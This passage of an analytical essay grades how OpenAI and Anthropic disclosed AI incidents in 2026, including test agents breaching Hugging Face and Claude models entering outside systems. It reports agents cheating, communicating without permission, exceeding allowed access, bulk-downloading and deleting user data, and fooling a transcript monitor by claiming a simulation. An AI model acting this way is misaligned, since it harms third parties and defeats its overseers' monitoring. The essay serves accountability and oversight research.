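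| 28 and 29 July | OpenAI adds short updates |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report and a summary |

OpenAI (2026) published its account two days after the alert of 19 July, which is fast. It wrote that its "security team discovered this anomalous activity internally". The alert was internal, but Hugging Face had announced the breach three days earlier, and Hugging Face's records helped OpenAI link the activity to the breach.

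The technical report ends with a table that times many of the agents' actions to the minute, but the table omits the alert of 27 June and the advice not to stop the test. The timeline in OpenAI's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), omits them too. They appear in the body of the technical report, where OpenAI gives no reason for the advice. The alert came two weeks before the breach and may have been the best chance to prevent it. OpenAI accepts that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response, and says it is still reviewing how its staff handled them.

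OpenAI described the severity of the breach in general terms rather than with a severity level. It called the breach "unprecedented" and later a "warning shot", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a significant security incident", as Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. The company has since promised a framework in which the severity of a model's behaviour triggers a set response.

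OpenAI attributes the incident to both the models' behaviour and gaps in its own safeguards. The agents cheated, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals. The safeguards OpenAI uses in its products were off during the tests, as was monitoring of the models' written reasoning. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

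Some of OpenAI's corrective actions are specific enough for an outsider to check. The company now requires monitoring of written reasoning in tests where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. After one of the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also promised clearer rules on who can approve a restart, but did not name the person or role.

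### Anthropic's changing account

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own tests for incidents. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had found three incidents by the next day. On 27 July it notified the three organisations whose systems its models had entered, and on 30 July it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic published quickly, a week after starting the search, but the earliest incident dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months.

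The account then changed a good deal. Anthropic published a follow-up on 9 September.

| | July account | September account |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Three, the earliest in April | Four, the earliest in January |
| Test records searched | 141,006 | About 481 million, of many kinds |
| Most serious harm to data | Access to a database with several hundred rows of live data | In the same incident, the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
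| Main cause | Tests left connected to the internet by mistake; models that believed they were in a simulation | The same mistake, plus models that reasoned with a bias and acted recklessly |
| Root cause of the models' behaviour | Not yet investigated in depth | Investigated; no single cause found |

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software around a model). In September it wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". For those claims, it had relied on the model's own written reasoning.

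Anthropic plainly and publicly corrected an early mistake, which is what a follow-up report is for. But the mistaken claim was in a list of differences between its incidents and OpenAI's, all favorable to Anthropic. An initial report is a bad place for a company to compare itself with a competitor, because that is when it knows least about its own case.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the company's corrective actions. The company had paused tests, built software that blocks attempts to leave a test environment, and written rules for outside testers, who must now check that an environment is sealed before each evaluation. Under the ranking from healthcare, the blocking software and better isolation are design controls.

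The September account also includes tests of the repairs, which revealed weaknesses that a list of promised improvements would not have shown. In a simulation, Claude Mythos 5, the model whose conduct worried Anthropic most, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models took harmful actions about 30% of the time. Anthropic's live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but a monitor that reads transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

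### The scores

The table below scores each case from 0 (nothing useful) to 2 (a full answer), based on everything the company itself had published about it. The row totals matter more than the column totals because they show which parts companies tend to leave out.

| Part | A full answer | GPT-4o | Claude's three faults | Hugging Face breach | Claude's test incidents | Total out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
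| Description | What the system did and should have done, with examples | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| People affected | A count of people and how the company arrived at it | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Severity | A level on a stated scale | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Dates | Onset, detection and containment, each to the day | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Cause | Causes, evidence and degree of certainty | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
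| Why checks missed it | Gaps in the checks and the human decisions behind them | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Corrective actions | An owner, a date and a test for each | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Sign-off | Approval by a named, independent person | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Another reader could set several of these scores a point higher or lower. The Hugging Face breach gets a 1 for sign-off because the security firm CrowdStrike validated key findings for OpenAI, and OpenAI put its remedies through internal and board-level review. Anthropic had arranged an outside inquiry, but it had not taken place when the September account came out. OpenAI gets a 1 for missed checks because of the unexplained advice of 27 June.

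Companies do well on questions that an engineer can answer from logs, but much worse on those a regulator or an injured person would ask first: how many people were harmed, how serious the company thinks the incident was, and who is responsible for the fix. In the two breaches, the companies mostly counted organisations, accounts and systems rather than people. "Several hundred rows" of a database could describe several hundred people or one person's orders. The companies may well have the missing information in their internal reports, in which case publishing a severity level would take very little extra work.

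### Reasons for holding details back

Three days after OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face breach, AI executives were publicly demanding more information. OpenAI replied that it had to complete its review before publishing a technical report, according to Fortune (2026). The company can reasonably wait a few weeks to explain the cause, and Anthropic's retraction shows the risk of explaining too early, but it should publish the dates it already knows without waiting for the review to finish.

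Security is a stronger reason to withhold details, but only until other companies have repaired the same flaws. The critics' best reply is to point to Hugging Face, which published a 23-page report on the breach on 29 July, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier post, as Fortune described. OpenAI's full report came out four weeks later, and *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes it as notably less technical than Hugging Face's. OpenAI's report also left out the exact instructions that its researchers had given the agents, and the company did not respond to Forlini's question about them. The comparison is a little unfair, because Hugging Face did not have to explain how anyone had trained the models. But if Hugging Face could safely publish that much, security cannot explain the whole difference between the reports.

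Withholding details of an incident can protect the people harmed as well as the company. Anthropic withheld most transcripts of its test incidents to protect the organisations affected, and released one with light redactions. That seems a reasonable compromise, although publishing the number of people affected would not identify any of them.

Companies also want to keep secrets from competitors. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a risk assessment by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The assessment is not an incident report, but companies could omit details of training from incident reports for the same reason, and those details often matter to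 the cause of an incident.

Litigation may also affect what companies publish, though they have little incentive to say so. OpenAI's technical report mentions that CrowdStrike and other experts were assisting its outside lawyers. Companies often hire investigators to assist their lawyers, hoping that legal privilege will keep some of the findings out of court. This does not prove that OpenAI left anything out, but it gives readers a reason to want a second account from someone else.

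METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote an outside report on the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts and could redact anything that was not public. In return, METR could describe these terms and state at the top of the report whether the redactions had removed anything important (METR, 2026). Any company could adopt that rule for its own reports, adding a line for each missing item that gives the reason for leaving it out and the date when that reason will lapse.

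The 91-page inquiry covered only 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had asked the outside investigators to analyse. This excluded the signs in May, the alert of 27 June and the company's response after 19 July, so the investigators examined the agents' actions but not the staff's. Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader, as it covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information.

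### What four reports cannot represent

These four cases come from two companies, and both published far more than they had to. The table omits developers that publish nothing, so a low score here should not count against a company more than publishing nothing would.

In each of these cases, people outside the company either noticed the problem or prompted the search for it, which probably makes the cases unusual. Users complained about GPT-4o and Claude, Hugging Face announced its own breach, and OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its records. An incident that only employees know about creates much less pressure to publish, and readers cannot tell from voluntary reports how many such incidents exist.

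Anthropic's larger search comes closest to showing how common such incidents are. Software scanned the 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for review. The review turned up no further incidents as severe as the four. But the search covered one company and one type of failure, and Anthropic decided what counted as severe. If every large developer ran the same search under a shared definition and published the count, even if it was zero, outsiders could begin to estimate how often such incidents happen.
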